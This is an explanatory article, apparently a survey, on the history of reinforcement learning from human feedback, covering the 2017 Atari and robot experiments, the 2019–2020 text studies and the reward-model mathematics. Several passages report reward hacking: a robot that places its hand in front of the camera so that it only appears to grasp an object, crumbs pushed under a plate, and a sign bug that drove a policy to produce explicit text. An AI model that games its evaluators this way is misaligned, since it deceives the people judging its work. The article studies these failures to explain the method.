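# Reinforcement learning from human feedback, from Atari games to InstructGPT

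## What is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and why was it tried?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine-learning system to behave in ways that people judge to be good. People compare samples of the system's behavior and choose the ones they prefer. A neural network called the reward model learns to predict these judgments, so it can score behavior that nobody has judged. The system is then trained to get high scores. In 2017, researchers at the artificial intelligence laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind used the method to teach programs to play Atari video games and move simulated robots. Between 2019 and 2022, OpenAI researchers applied it to language models, first to shape the style of short texts and to produce summaries, and then to train InstructGPT to follow instructions.

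### Reinforcement learning, with one game as the example

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error from a numerical signal. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, explain the standard terms using *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player's character climbs and jumps through rooms full of traps. The state is the information available to the agent, here the current screen image or the last few images combined to show movement. At every time step, the agent picks an action from a fixed set, such as stepping left or jumping. It then receives a reward, a number based on the game's score, which is usually zero because points are rare in this game. The policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each action in a given state. In recent systems, the policy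 is a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters. An episode is one run of the game from start to finish.

The agent is trained to maximize the sum of its rewards over time, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 sets how much less later rewards count. With a factor of 0.99, a reward of 100 points a hundred steps ahead counts as about 37 points now. Many algorithms also train a value function, which estimates how much reward is still to come from a given state. This helps with credit assignment, the problem of identifying which earlier actions led to a reward. If the figure climbs down a ladder and picks up a key half a minute later, the algorithm has to determine that climbing down the ladder helped.

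All of this presupposes that somebody has written down the reward. For an Atari game the manufacturer did so long ago.

### Language models, with one question as the example

A language model works on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. To generate text, it picks one, appends it and repeats. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the usual order of training, which starts with pretraining. Pretraining uses a very large body of text to raise the probability that the model gives to the token that actually came next.

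A pretrained language model might be asked who the president of South Africa is. It can produce a good deal of text about South African politics, but it may not answer the question, because a list of further quiz questions is also a plausible continuation. Supervised fine-tuning narrows the range of likely continuations. People write good answers to many prompts, and the model is trained on those answers until it imitates them.

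The terms used for games apply loosely to language models. The language model is the policy, the prompt is the state and the response is the action. In the example, one model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political offices change hands, so the user should check a recent source. The person who saw both answers preferred the second. A judgment that one of two or more behaviors is better is called a comparison.

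### Goals that people can recognize but not write down

Most tasks have no built-in score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how to construct that function. A rough formula is easy to write, but an agent can satisfy it without doing what the person who wrote it wanted. For example, a robot that earns reward when its camera detects no crumbs can push the crumbs under a plate.

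One way to avoid writing a reward formula is to use demonstrations. The agent can copy what a person does, or an algorithm can infer a reward from the person's behavior (inverse reinforcement learning) and train the agent on that. Both methods need someone who can perform the task, and a person cannot easily steer a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human one. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, add the example of piloting a simulated helicopter, where the demonstrator would first have to become an expert. They argue from intuition that evaluating a performance takes less thought than giving one. Demonstrations are easier to get for text, because people can write answers. But Liu and colleagues point out that good answers are expensive and that qualities such as tone or creativity have no single correct response to imitate. Comparing two candidate answers is often much easier than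 writing an ideal one.

A person could also watch the agent and supply the reward directly, but a deep reinforcement learning system may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. At one score per second, a thousand hours would require 3.6 million scores.

RLHF avoids this problem by having people judge a small sample and using the reward model to score the rest. In the 2017 experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. But the agent then maximizes an estimate of what people like, and training can push the policy toward behavior that the estimate wrongly scores highly. Christiano and colleagues countered this by collecting new judgments while the agent trained. The later language-model systems subtracted a penalty from the reward when the policy moved away from its starting point.

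### From comparisons to scores: the Bradley–Terry model

Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people found them easier to give than absolute scores in some domains, and the comparisons were just as useful for learning. Reinforcement learning still needs a number, though, and "A is better than B" is not one. The bridge is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every item has a hidden score and that the scores fix how often people will prefer one item to another. If A has score a and B has score b, then

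P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b))).

The right-hand form is the logistic function of the score difference. It gives 0.5 when the scores are equal. If A scores 1.3 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 0.8 and 1 / (1 + exp(−0.8)) ≈ 0.69, so the model predicts that people will choose A about 69% of the time. A difference of 2 gives 0.88. Elo ratings in chess use the same principle to estimate the probability that one player beats another from the difference in their ratings.

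Fitting a reward model reverses this calculation by estimating the scores from known judgments. For each comparison, the training procedure computes the probability of the person's choice under the current scores and uses its negative logarithm as the loss. In the example, the loss is about 0.37 if the person chose A. If the person chose B, which had a probability of only 0.31 under the scores, the loss is about 1.17, and the procedure then raises B's score relative to A's. For a video clip, the score is the sum of the predicted rewards at each step; for a language model, it is usually one number for the whole response.

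Adding the same constant to every score does not change these predictions, because the constant cancels in the subtraction. With scores of 101.3 and 100.5, the difference is still 0.8 and the probability still 0.69. Comparisons can therefore show how good a behavior is relative to others, but not whether it is good in an absolute sense. Doubling the scores, however, raises the difference to 1.6 and the predicted probability to 0.83, so the spread of the scores reflects how consistently people choose.

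Adding a constant to every reward can change what the agent learns. In a game that may end early, for example, an extra point at every step rewards the agent just for staying alive. Christiano and colleagues shifted and rescaled the predicted rewards to have an average of zero and a constant spread. This is a common step in reinforcement learning, but they thought it particularly apt here because comparisons don't determine the zero point.

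The model also assumes that all the judgments reflect one underlying scale plus noise. Liu and colleagues stress that real feedback varies from one annotator to the next. If half the annotators prefer long answers and half prefer short ones, a single set of scores will rate both lengths about equally, which matches neither group's preferences.

### Forerunners, 2008 to 2014

None of these ingredients was new in 2017. In the TAMER framework ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), a person watches an agent and signals approval or disapproval, and the agent learns to predict that signal. In the experiments in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), trainers gave the signal by pressing one of two keys. Nine people trained agents to play the puzzle game Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines on average, compared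 with 5 for the best competing method at that stage. Other methods did much better with far more practice. A genetic algorithm, which breeds good players over many generations, reached 586,103 lines per game after 3,000 games.

TAMER already had a learned model of human judgment, but used it differently from RLHF. The agent took the action with the highest predicted approval at that moment and did not add up future rewards, on the theory that an attentive trainer has already considered long-term effects. Knox and Stone wrote in their first paper that the algorithm should not be seen as reinforcement learning in the usual sense.

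The arrangement requires a trainer who can respond within moments of each action. This was possible in Tetris because the agent took less than one action per second. In the second test task, driving an underpowered car out of a valley, actions came about every 150 milliseconds, so the algorithm had to spread each of the trainer's key presses over the actions of the preceding fraction of a second. The reward model was linear, a weighted sum of game features that the researchers had defined, and an agent could learn both tasks in a few episodes. The restriction to such simple tasks came partly from the tools of the time, since Zhang and colleagues describe a 2018 version with deep networks that learned Atari bowling from screen images.

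*APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) replaced key presses with rankings. The agent completes a whole run of the task, called a trajectory, and an expert says whether it beats the best one so far. The algorithm fits a linear utility function to these answers and picks a next policy whose ranking is likely to be useful. After about 15 rankings, it matched a method that started from an expert's demonstration on two small simulated problems, the same car and a twelve-month schedule of cancer drug doses.

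In the 2012 paper, a clustering algorithm grouped the agent's sensor and motor readings into typical situations, and the features were the shares of time the agent spent in each. Christiano and colleagues later described this line of work as relying on hand-coded features, which is not quite right for that paper. Its more important limits were that the utility was linear, the tasks were tiny, and a program that followed a fixed rule stood in for the expert. Whole runs are also slow to watch, and Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, conceded that long demonstrations make ranking errors more likely.

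Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli proposed using short excerpts in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, also in 2012. In their system, an expert sees two short trajectories that begin in the same state and chooses the one closer to the desired behavior. The trajectories were ten steps long in most of the tests. The formula for the expert's answer resembles Bradley–Terry, but uses the normal distribution's curve instead of the logistic one. The researchers assume that the expert has a target policy in mind, and their system infers that policy's parameters from the answers instead of learning a general reward and then training against it.

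The method also needs a simulator that can start from any chosen state, and some prior idea of which starting states are worth asking about. In the experiments, a program that knew the target policy gave all the answers, with random errors that matched the model's assumptions. The results on four standard control problems therefore show that the inference works when its assumptions hold, but they don't show whether it would work with people.

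The 2017 work combined Wilson's short excerpts with Akrour's general scheme of learning a utility from preferences, and replaced the linear models with deep networks. The short excerpts made comparisons faster to collect. Christiano and colleagues report that they gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as the Akrour experiments, using less than ten times the human time.

### The papers from 2017 to 2022

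Researchers had tried reinforcement learning on text before, but the path from Atari games to InstructGPT runs through five papers:

- **2017:** Christiano and colleagues train agents on Atari games and simulated robots from comparisons of clips one to two seconds long.
- **2018:** Borja Ibarz and colleagues combine comparisons with human demonstrations on nine Atari games.
- **2019:** Daniel Ziegler and colleagues apply the method to a pretrained language model, for text style and summarization.
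- **2020:** Nisan Stiennon and colleagues concentrate on summarization.
- **2022:** Long Ouyang and colleagues train InstructGPT to follow instructions, with supervised fine-tuning, a reward model and reinforcement learning in sequence.

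## How did the 2017 system learn Atari games and robot movements from comparisons?

Christiano and colleagues tested their method mainly on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games that already had a reward. They hid that reward from the agent, which had to learn the goal from comparisons alone, and then used the hidden reward to measure how well it had done. They also tested three behaviors for which no reward existed.

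### Three processes running at once

The system trains a policy and a reward model through three processes. The first runs the policy in the game or simulator. At every step, the reward model assigns a number to the agent's observation and action, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the sum of those numbers. The second process cuts clips from the recorded behavior and shows them in pairs to a person, who can pick either clip, call a tie or answer "can't tell". The third refits the reward model to these comparisons and sends the new version to the first process. No process waits for the others, so the reward model can change at any moment while the policy trains.

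A clip lasted 1.5 seconds in the robot tasks (15 to 60 steps, depending on the robot) and about 1.7 seconds in Atari (25 steps). The two clips in a pair almost never began in the same situation, which can make them awkward to compare. Wilson and colleagues avoided this by restarting their simulator from chosen states, but players can't reach most randomly chosen states in an Atari game.

The first comparisons came from an untrained policy acting at random. For Atari there were 500 of them, and the reward model trained on these for 200 passes before the policy began to learn, because a policy trained on a meaningless reward may learn behavior it can't unlearn. For the robots, a quarter of all comparisons came from this opening stage. After that, comparisons were collected less and less often. The rate had halved after 5 million frames in Atari and after 2 million in the robot tasks. This schedule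 was a compromise between making the reward model usable early and saving some labels for situations the agent reaches only once it has improved. The exact schedule may not matter much. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) compared falling, rising and constant rates in *B-Pref*, a set of benchmark tasks with simulated labelers, and saw no big gain from varying the rate in most tasks.

### From one comparison to a reward for every step

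The reward model scores single steps, but people judge whole clips. To connect the two, the system adds up the predicted rewards over each clip and puts the totals into the Bradley–Terry formula. If R1 and R2 are the totals for clips 1 and 2, then

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2)).

If the predicted rewards for two clips total 1.2 and 0.4, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is 0.69. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that the person answers at random 10% of the time, which lowers the prediction to 0.9 × 0.69 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.67.

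This correction matters more when the clips' totals are far apart. Suppose the totals differ by 10 and the person hits the wrong key. The plain formula gives the chosen clip a probability of about 0.00005, so the loss is 10. With the correction, the probability of either answer never falls below 0.05, so the loss is only about 3 and one mistake cannot distort the reward model much.

The training procedure minimizes the cross-entropy loss over all stored comparisons:

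loss = − Σ [ μ(1) log P(clip 1 preferred) + μ(2) log P(clip 2 preferred) ].

Here μ(1) is 1 and μ(2) is 0 if the person chose clip 1, and the reverse if the person chose clip 2. After a tie, both are 0.5. The system discards "can't tell" answers. In the example, the loss is 0.40 if the person chose clip 1, 1.11 if the person chose clip 2, and 0.76 after a tie. The loss for a tie would drop to 0.69 if the two totals were equal, so ties push the totals together.

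A single comparison can't show which of the 25 steps in a clip led the person to choose or reject it, because every step's reward counts equally toward the clip's total. The network has to learn this from many pairs. If people keep preferring clips in which the agent's ship shoots an enemy, and those clips have little else in common, the network learns to give the steps around the shot a higher reward.

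The formula also assumes that people judge a clip only by the sum of its rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, dispute this with the example of two cars near a brick wall. One is speeding toward the wall but has not hit it when the clip ends. The other scrapes the wall but avoids a crash. The first clip has the higher total because the car has not yet lost any points, but most people would probably prefer the second. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far its actions fall short of the best ones available. When they collected human judgments in a simple grid world, regret predicted the answers better than summed reward did, and policies trained using regret tended to be better too.

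The regret formula, in turn, assumes that people can recognize the best action when they see it. The 2017 contractors were also told to judge only what they saw happen in the clip, which probably brought their answers closer to a sum of rewards. *SP3O* (2026), which proposes a formula between the two, notes that most work on learning from preferences still uses the sum.

### Three reward models and a moving target

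A neural network trained on only a few thousand comparisons may simply memorize them. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained three reward models in parallel and averaged their outputs. Each model trained on its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement, so some comparisons appeared several times and others not at all. For each model, the researchers also held back 1/e of the data, about 37%, for testing.

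The system used the held-back comparisons to set the strength of its regularization, a penalty on large network weights that makes memorizing harder. It adjusted the penalty to keep the loss on held-back data between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on training data. A higher ratio is a sign that the model is memorizing and needs a stronger penalty. A ratio close to 1 means that the penalty may be too strong and the model could learn more from the data. To limit memorization further, the Atari models also used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training.

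The researchers also used the three models to choose which clips to show people. The system drew about ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, had each model predict the person's answer, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most. A pair with predictions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 would go to a person before one with 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6. When the predictions already agree, the person's answer is less likely to change them. The researchers called this method a crude approximation of the ideal, which would be to estimate how much each answer would improve the result.

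Before averaging, the system normalized each model's rewards. It gave the rewards a standard deviation of 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari. The Atari value let the researchers keep the training settings that already worked with the real game score. This step is easy to get wrong. Matthew Rahtz, who rebuilt the system as a side project, reports in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018) that faulty normalization of the rewards and the screen images held him up for a couple of months. The fault was hard to find because his reward model predicted comparisons accurately all that time, even though the policy could not learn from its rewards.

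Because the reward kept changing, the researchers trained the policy with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the action probabilities directly from recent behavior. For Atari they used advantage actor-critic (A2C). It ran 16 copies of the game side by side and updated the policy after every five steps, raising the probability of actions that turned out better than the value function had estimated. For the robots they used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how much a single update can change the policy.

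The researchers kept almost all the standard settings of both algorithms. They adjusted only TRPO's entropy bonus, a small extra reward for keeping actions varied. Without it, a policy could settle on one way of moving and never try behavior that a later version of the reward model would score highly.

### Hiding the score and the end of the game

Atari games show the score on the screen. A reward model could learn to infer the reward from those digits alone, so the researchers covered the score with a black box in all seven games. They also covered the count of enemy ships in *BeamRider* and the speedometer in the racing game *Enduro*.

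The end of an episode can also reveal information about the task, though less obviously. A simulated walking robot normally starts over when it falls, so an agent that earns a little reward at every step will learn to stay on its feet even if nobody has told it that falling is bad. To prevent this, Christiano and colleagues let the robot simulations run on after a fall and replaced the ending with a penalty in the true reward, which the agent had to learn about from the comparisons. In Atari, they withheld the signals that mark a lost life or the end of a game, so the agent experienced one continuous episode.

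The researchers also removed the original robot rewards' penalty for large torques (the turning forces in the joints) because the human judges couldn't see torque in a video.

### Eight simulated robots

The robot tasks ran in the physics simulator MuJoCo and ranged from balancing a pendulum to making a four-legged "Ant" walk. For each task, the researchers trained one agent on 700 human comparisons. Contractors who knew neither the tasks nor the algorithm gave most of the labels, but one researcher labeled the Reacher and Cheetah tasks because time was short.

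The study compared the agents trained on human labels with two other groups. Agents in the first group each trained on 350, 700 or 1,400 synthetic labels, made by a program that had access to the true reward and always picked the clip with the higher total. Agents in the second group trained on the true reward itself by ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers scored all of the agents by the true reward.

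With 700 labels, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight tasks, though training was less stable. Human labels were usually only slightly less effective than synthetic ones, but in the worst case it took about twice as many human labels to get the same result.

On the Ant task, human labels did clearly better than synthetic ones. The contractors had instructions to prefer clips where the robot stood upright, and to consider its speed only after that. This guided learning better than the true reward, which also includes a bonus for staying upright. The advantage seems to have come at least as much from the instruction as from the people who followed it.

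With 1,400 synthetic labels, agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward, even though the labels contained no information beyond that reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward was "better shaped". Behavior that usually comes before a high reward tends to appear in preferred clips, so the reward model gives it some credit of its own, and the agent gets useful signals earlier. In the conference version, they added that differences in reward scale or in the entropy bonus might also be responsible.

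One of the anonymous reviewers of Christiano and colleagues' paper was not satisfied with this explanation. The reviewer thought synthetic labels should do strictly worse than the reward they come from, and that the result needed a more rigorous analysis. Rahtz later saw something that fits the shaping account. In the notes to his code, *learning from human preferences*, he reports that a reward model trained on synthetic labels for the table-tennis game *Pong* seemed to give a small reward whenever the agent hit the ball, although the game itself only rewards points. He based this impression on the reward graph of one game, and nobody in these studies tested whether such extra rewards caused the better performance.

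Each result with human labels comes from a single training run, whereas the results for synthetic labels and the true reward are averages of five runs for the robots and three for Atari. Reinforcement learning results can vary a lot between runs of the same setup. When Rahtz repeated a setup that had worked on a very simple task, moving a dot to the middle of a square, it succeeded in only one of three attempts. So a gap between human and synthetic labels on any one task could be luck. The general finding that human labels work is more reliable, because it held on most of the fifteen tasks.

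### Seven Atari games

For each Atari game, people gave 5,500 comparisons while the agent trained for 50 million steps. Each comparison used two 25-step clips, which adds up to 275,000 steps, or about half a percent of the agent's experience.

The Atari results were more mixed than the robot results. In *BeamRider* and *Pong*, agents trained with only 3,300 synthetic labels did as well or nearly as well as agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. In *Seaquest* and *Qbert*, the agents trained with synthetic labels eventually came near that level but took longer. In *Space Invaders* and *Breakout*, they never reached it but still improved, often clearing the first level of *Space Invaders* and scoring about 20 points in *Breakout*, or 50 with enough labels.

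In most games, human labels worked about as well as the same number of synthetic labels, or slightly worse. Training with 5,500 human labels often gave about the same results as training with 3,300 synthetic ones. Christiano and colleagues considered three possible reasons for the gap: people make mistakes, different contractors judged by different standards within one run, and contractors worked at uneven hours, so many labels could cover the same narrow stage of the agent's progress. Later work makes the first reason plausible. Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms of this type with a simulated teacher that gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, and both often did poorly.

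*Qbert* was the clearest failure. With human labels the agent never learned to finish the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing to watch. Synthetic labels did much better in the same game, which supports this explanation, since they are computed from the true reward and don't depend on anyone understanding the clips. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote in *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement of the work, that the method "failed to work at all" in games like *Qbert* and *Breakout*. That is too strong for *Breakout*, at least with synthetic labels, because those agents did learn to score.

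In *Enduro*, by contrast, the agent trained on people's labels did better than the one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. The player is rewarded for overtaking other cars, but an agent that starts with random movements almost never overtakes any, so it gets hardly any reward to learn from. Synthetic labels have the same problem, because two clips in which no car is overtaken count as a tie. The human labelers tended to favor any progress toward passing a car, which gave the agent something to learn from. Leike and colleagues describe the *Enduro* result as superhuman. Christiano and colleagues compare it to that of another reinforcement learning algorithm, deep Q-networks (DQN), which had reached a similar level using the game's own score. The human labels therefore made up for one algorithm's weak exploration but did not take the agent beyond what ordinary reinforcement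 learning could do.

### The backflip and other behaviors without a reward

All of these tests used tasks that did not really need human feedback. To show what the method was for, the researchers also taught the system three behaviors that had no ready-made reward, and gave the comparisons themselves.

The best-known example is the backflip. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot called the Hopper could flip backward, land upright and repeat the movement. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the policy went through about 70 hours of experience in that time, simulated much faster than real time. The person watched about 45 minutes of clips in total.

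For comparison, the OpenAI researchers spent two hours writing a reward formula for the same trick. The formula multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a factor that grew with the robot's height, the work done by its joints and its backward movement. The robot trained with it did flip, but less elegantly than the one that had learned from comparisons. The researchers judged elegance themselves from the videos, without a numerical measure.

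The second behavior was running forward on one leg, which a two-legged "Half-Cheetah" learned from 800 comparisons. The third was driving level with other cars in *Enduro* instead of passing them, which an agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons. It did this for much of the race, but changes in the background confused it. Rahtz reproduced the *Enduro* behavior with human labels, in a shortened race with unchanging weather. He noticed that a labeler ends up comparing nearly every position a car can have on the track, so he was unsure whether the reward model had generalized from its examples or mostly memorized them.

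Human judges can also be wrong. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The people watching couldn't judge depth and gave it credit. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines as a depth cue. The reward model may have predicted the human judgments perfectly well, so a better fit to the labels would not have helped.

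### What happened when the researchers removed parts

To find out which parts mattered, Christiano and colleagues removed or replaced them one at a time and retrained the system, using 700 synthetic labels per robot task and 5,500 per Atari game. Gathering all labels at the start of training sometimes led to bizarre behavior. Another variant used a single reward model with random queries, and another dropped the penalty on large weights. The other three changed the clips, the type of feedback, or the choice of queries.

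When the researchers tested single frames instead of clips in the robot tasks, they found that they would need many more comparisons to get the same results. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame, so the best length depends on how long people take to judge each clip. In early trials, cutting clips below one to two seconds saved hardly any time, because people still had to understand the situation first. Above that length, judging time grew in proportion to clip length. The researchers chose the shortest clips in this proportional range.

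In another variant, the program reported the true total reward of each clip instead of comparing clips, and the reward model learned to predict that number. Comparisons worked much better in the robot tasks, probably because rewards there vary greatly in size, and much of the training of a model that predicts exact amounts goes toward fitting the extreme cases. In Atari, the researchers had reduced every reward to a value between −1 and 1, which largely removes this problem, and neither type of feedback was consistently better. The researchers chose comparisons mainly because people found it hard to give consistent scores, and an experiment in which a program gives the feedback can't test that reason. Their evidence that comparisons work better for people was their experience with their labelers, and they did not report a controlled test.

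The system chose pairs on which its three reward models disagreed, in order to reduce the number of labels it needed, but in some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. Rahtz also had more success with random pairs in his early experiments. He wondered whether the method selects too many unusual moments and too few common ones, or whether three models give a poor estimate of uncertainty.

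Later results are mixed. Lee and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot with a newer algorithm and found that choosing uncertain pairs clearly beat choosing pairs at random. Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) found only a modest gain from uncertain pairs in *LEMUR*, a system that learns from several teachers with conflicting goals, and used random pairs. The benefit seems to depend on the task and the algorithm, and random choice is a reasonable default.

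Rahtz's version also shows that several parts of the 2017 system were optional, at least for simple games. He trained *Pong* with synthetic labels and *Enduro* with human labels, using a single reward model, a constant rate of queries, no weight penalty and no allowance for random answers.

### What it cost

Christiano and colleagues estimated that training one Atari agent took about $25 of computing, for a day on a rented machine with 16 processors and one graphics card. It also took about $36 of labor, for 5,000 labels that required about five hours of work at the US minimum wage. Because the computing already cost nearly as much as the labor, they concluded that reducing the number of labels much further would bring little benefit.

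The estimate appears only in the preprint, and it covers one successful run by people who already had a working system. Rahtz's reproduction took eight months and about $850 of computing. Much of that money went to repeating runs several times, because training was too unstable for him to trust a single result.

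## What did the 2019 and 2020 experiments on text find?

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI tried the method on a language model in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They started from a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had pretrained on a large collection of web pages. In two of their four tasks, the model had to continue a story in a given style. In the other two, it had to summarize a news article or a Reddit post.

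The style tasks went well, but the summaries disappointed the researchers. OpenAI returned to summarization in a second study in 2020 and changed most of the setup.

### Choosing the best of four

All four tasks used the same kind of label. GPT-2 wrote four responses to a prompt, and a labeler hired through the company Scale AI picked the best one. Showing four responses instead of two makes better use of the labeler's time, because reading the prompt takes equally long either way. The Bradley–Terry formula extends naturally to this case. If the reward model gives the four responses the scores r1 to r4, then

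P(response 1 chosen) = exp(r1) / (exp(r1) + exp(r2) + exp(r3) + exp(r4)).

If four responses score 1.3, 0.5, 0 and −0.2, the labeler should choose the first about 51% of the time. If the only alternative were the second response, the figure would be 69%. The loss is calculated from the probability of the labeler's choice, as it is for pairs.

The policy then trained against the reward model for two million responses, using an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). A penalty for drifting from the original model helped keep the text coherent.

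### Happy and descriptive continuations

The prompts for the style tasks were excerpts of 32 to 64 tokens from BookCorpus, a collection of books, and the model continued each one with up to 24 tokens. Labelers chose the most positive and happy continuation in the sentiment task and the one with the most vivid physical detail in the descriptiveness task.

To compare two models, the researchers showed labelers 1,024 new excerpts, each with two continuations from each model. Three labelers judged each excerpt, and the majority decided which model won. After training on 5,000 labels, the sentiment model beat the untuned model on 88% of the excerpts, and the descriptiveness model beat it on 86%.

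Increasing the number of labels from 5,000 to 20,000 hardly helped. Models trained on 5,000 labels won 48% of the sentiment comparisons and 47% of the descriptiveness comparisons against models trained on 20,000. For sentiment, even 2,500 labels were enough. People had labeled only text from the starting model, and collecting labels throughout training brought no clear gain. Ziegler and colleagues point to earlier evidence that pretrained language models can learn to recognize sentiment from very few examples. The model may already have been able to recognize the relevant qualities and needed labels only to learn which ones people wanted.

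The researchers also ran the sentiment task with synthetic labels. They trained a classifier to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones and treated its output as the true reward. A smaller GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, needed 20,000 to 60,000 synthetic labels to do nearly as well as a policy trained directly on the classifier's output. That is many more than the 5,000 human labels, but the synthetic test measured how close the policy came to the reward that direct training could reach, while the human test measured only how often people preferred one continuation to another.

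The classifier was a poor substitute for people. In 77% of cases, labelers preferred the model trained on 5,000 human labels to a model trained on the classifier's output. Samples from the two models suggest a reason. In one excerpt, Ailia looks up at a man called Gunnar and rises to her feet. The model trained on the classifier continued with "I love this. I love this whole room," which reads more like a hotel review than part of the story. The model trained on human labels wrote that Gunnar smiled at Ailia and waited for her to smile back.

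One accident showed how closely the policy followed its reward. A change to the code flipped the sign of the reward, so the policy learned to write what labelers liked least. Usually this would have produced gibberish, but the same bug flipped the sign of the penalty for drifting from the original model, and the text stayed fluent. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the policy soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training, so they found out only when it had finished.

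### Summaries of news articles and Reddit posts

For summarization, the researchers used two existing datasets. CNN/Daily Mail pairs news articles with short highlights from the news sites, and TL;DR ("too long; didn't read") pairs Reddit posts with the summaries their authors added. The researchers cut each text to at most 500 tokens, added "TL;DR:" at the end, and let the model continue for up to 75 tokens.

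The main models started from the untuned GPT-2 and never trained on the human-written reference summaries. For each dataset, they learned from 60,000 labels that people supplied throughout training as the policy changed. The researchers compared these models with several alternatives, again using 1,024 texts and three labelers per text. One alternative, called lead-3, copies the first three sentences of the text and involves no learning.

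| The model trained on 60,000 labels, compared with | Wins on TL;DR | Wins on CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 with supervised fine-tuning on the references | 97% | 80% |
| Supervised fine-tuning followed by training on 60,000 labels | 80% | 74% |
| Human-written references | 96% | 84% |
| Lead-3 (the first three sentences) | 45% | 40% |

Copying the opening sentences takes no understanding of the text, yet it did even better (last row) than the fairly small language model in the fourth row. That makes it hard to believe that the model had learned to summarize far better than people, as its result might suggest. In a direct comparison, labelers also preferred lead-3 to the references on 97% of the Reddit posts and 89% of the news articles.

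ROUGE, an automatic measure that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with the reference, ranked the models differently than the labelers did. On Reddit posts, the model that combined both kinds of training had the highest average score, 12.5, while the supervised model scored 11.9 and the model trained only on labels scored 11.2. This disagreement is not surprising, because ROUGE measures resemblance to the references, which these labelers did not like.

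Some of the other comparisons look like noise. On Reddit posts, the model trained on 60,000 labels won only 40% of the time against one trained on 30,000. On news, the 60,000-label model won 47% of the time against one trained on 15,000. Reinforcement learning varies from run to run, and repeating a run with new human labels was expensive. The results don't show how many labels summarization needs, although the large gaps in the table are unlikely to come from chance alone.

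### Models that learned to copy

The researchers examined the summaries and found that the models had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source text. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) gives the share of sentences in each kind of summary that do not appear in the source, and the copying rates below are calculated from those figures. The researchers also read 30 summaries per model and dataset and counted how many made only claims the text supported.

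| Summaries from | Sentences copied whole, TL;DR | Sentences copied whole, CNN/Daily Mail | Accurate summaries, TL;DR | Accurate summaries, CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-2 | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Training on 60,000 labels | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then 60,000 labels | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
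| Human references | 1% | 3% | not counted | not counted |

Ziegler and colleagues called their models "smart copiers" because the models varied what they copied. On news articles, 78% of the summaries began with the same three words as the article, but only 1.4% did when the article opened with a label such as "Winner:" or "Fully charged:". On Reddit, the share was 28% overall and 0.2% for posts that began with a greeting or a filler word such as "hi" or "okay". But the untuned GPT-2 almost never copied such openings either. The tuned models may have kept this tendency from pretraining, so the result does not show that the reward model could distinguish useful sentences from useless ones.

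Copying made the summaries more truthful, because a sentence taken from an article usually stays true. The models that paraphrased often swapped names or joined parts of different sentences into a false statement. Their summaries read naturally, but most of those for Reddit posts contained something the post did not support.

### Why did labelers choose copied text?

The researchers offered two explanations. The first is that copying was the easiest way to be accurate. They told labelers to mark down information that wasn't in the text but didn't tell them to mark down copying. The untuned model sometimes copied, and labelers chose those summaries because they were accurate. Each round of training then made copying more common.

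On this account, the labelers did what the researchers had asked. Only 6 of 30 summaries from the untuned model were accurate, so a careful reader would often have picked the copied one. The same reasoning can explain why the model that combined both kinds of training lost to the copying model, since only 11 of 30 of its Reddit summaries were accurate.

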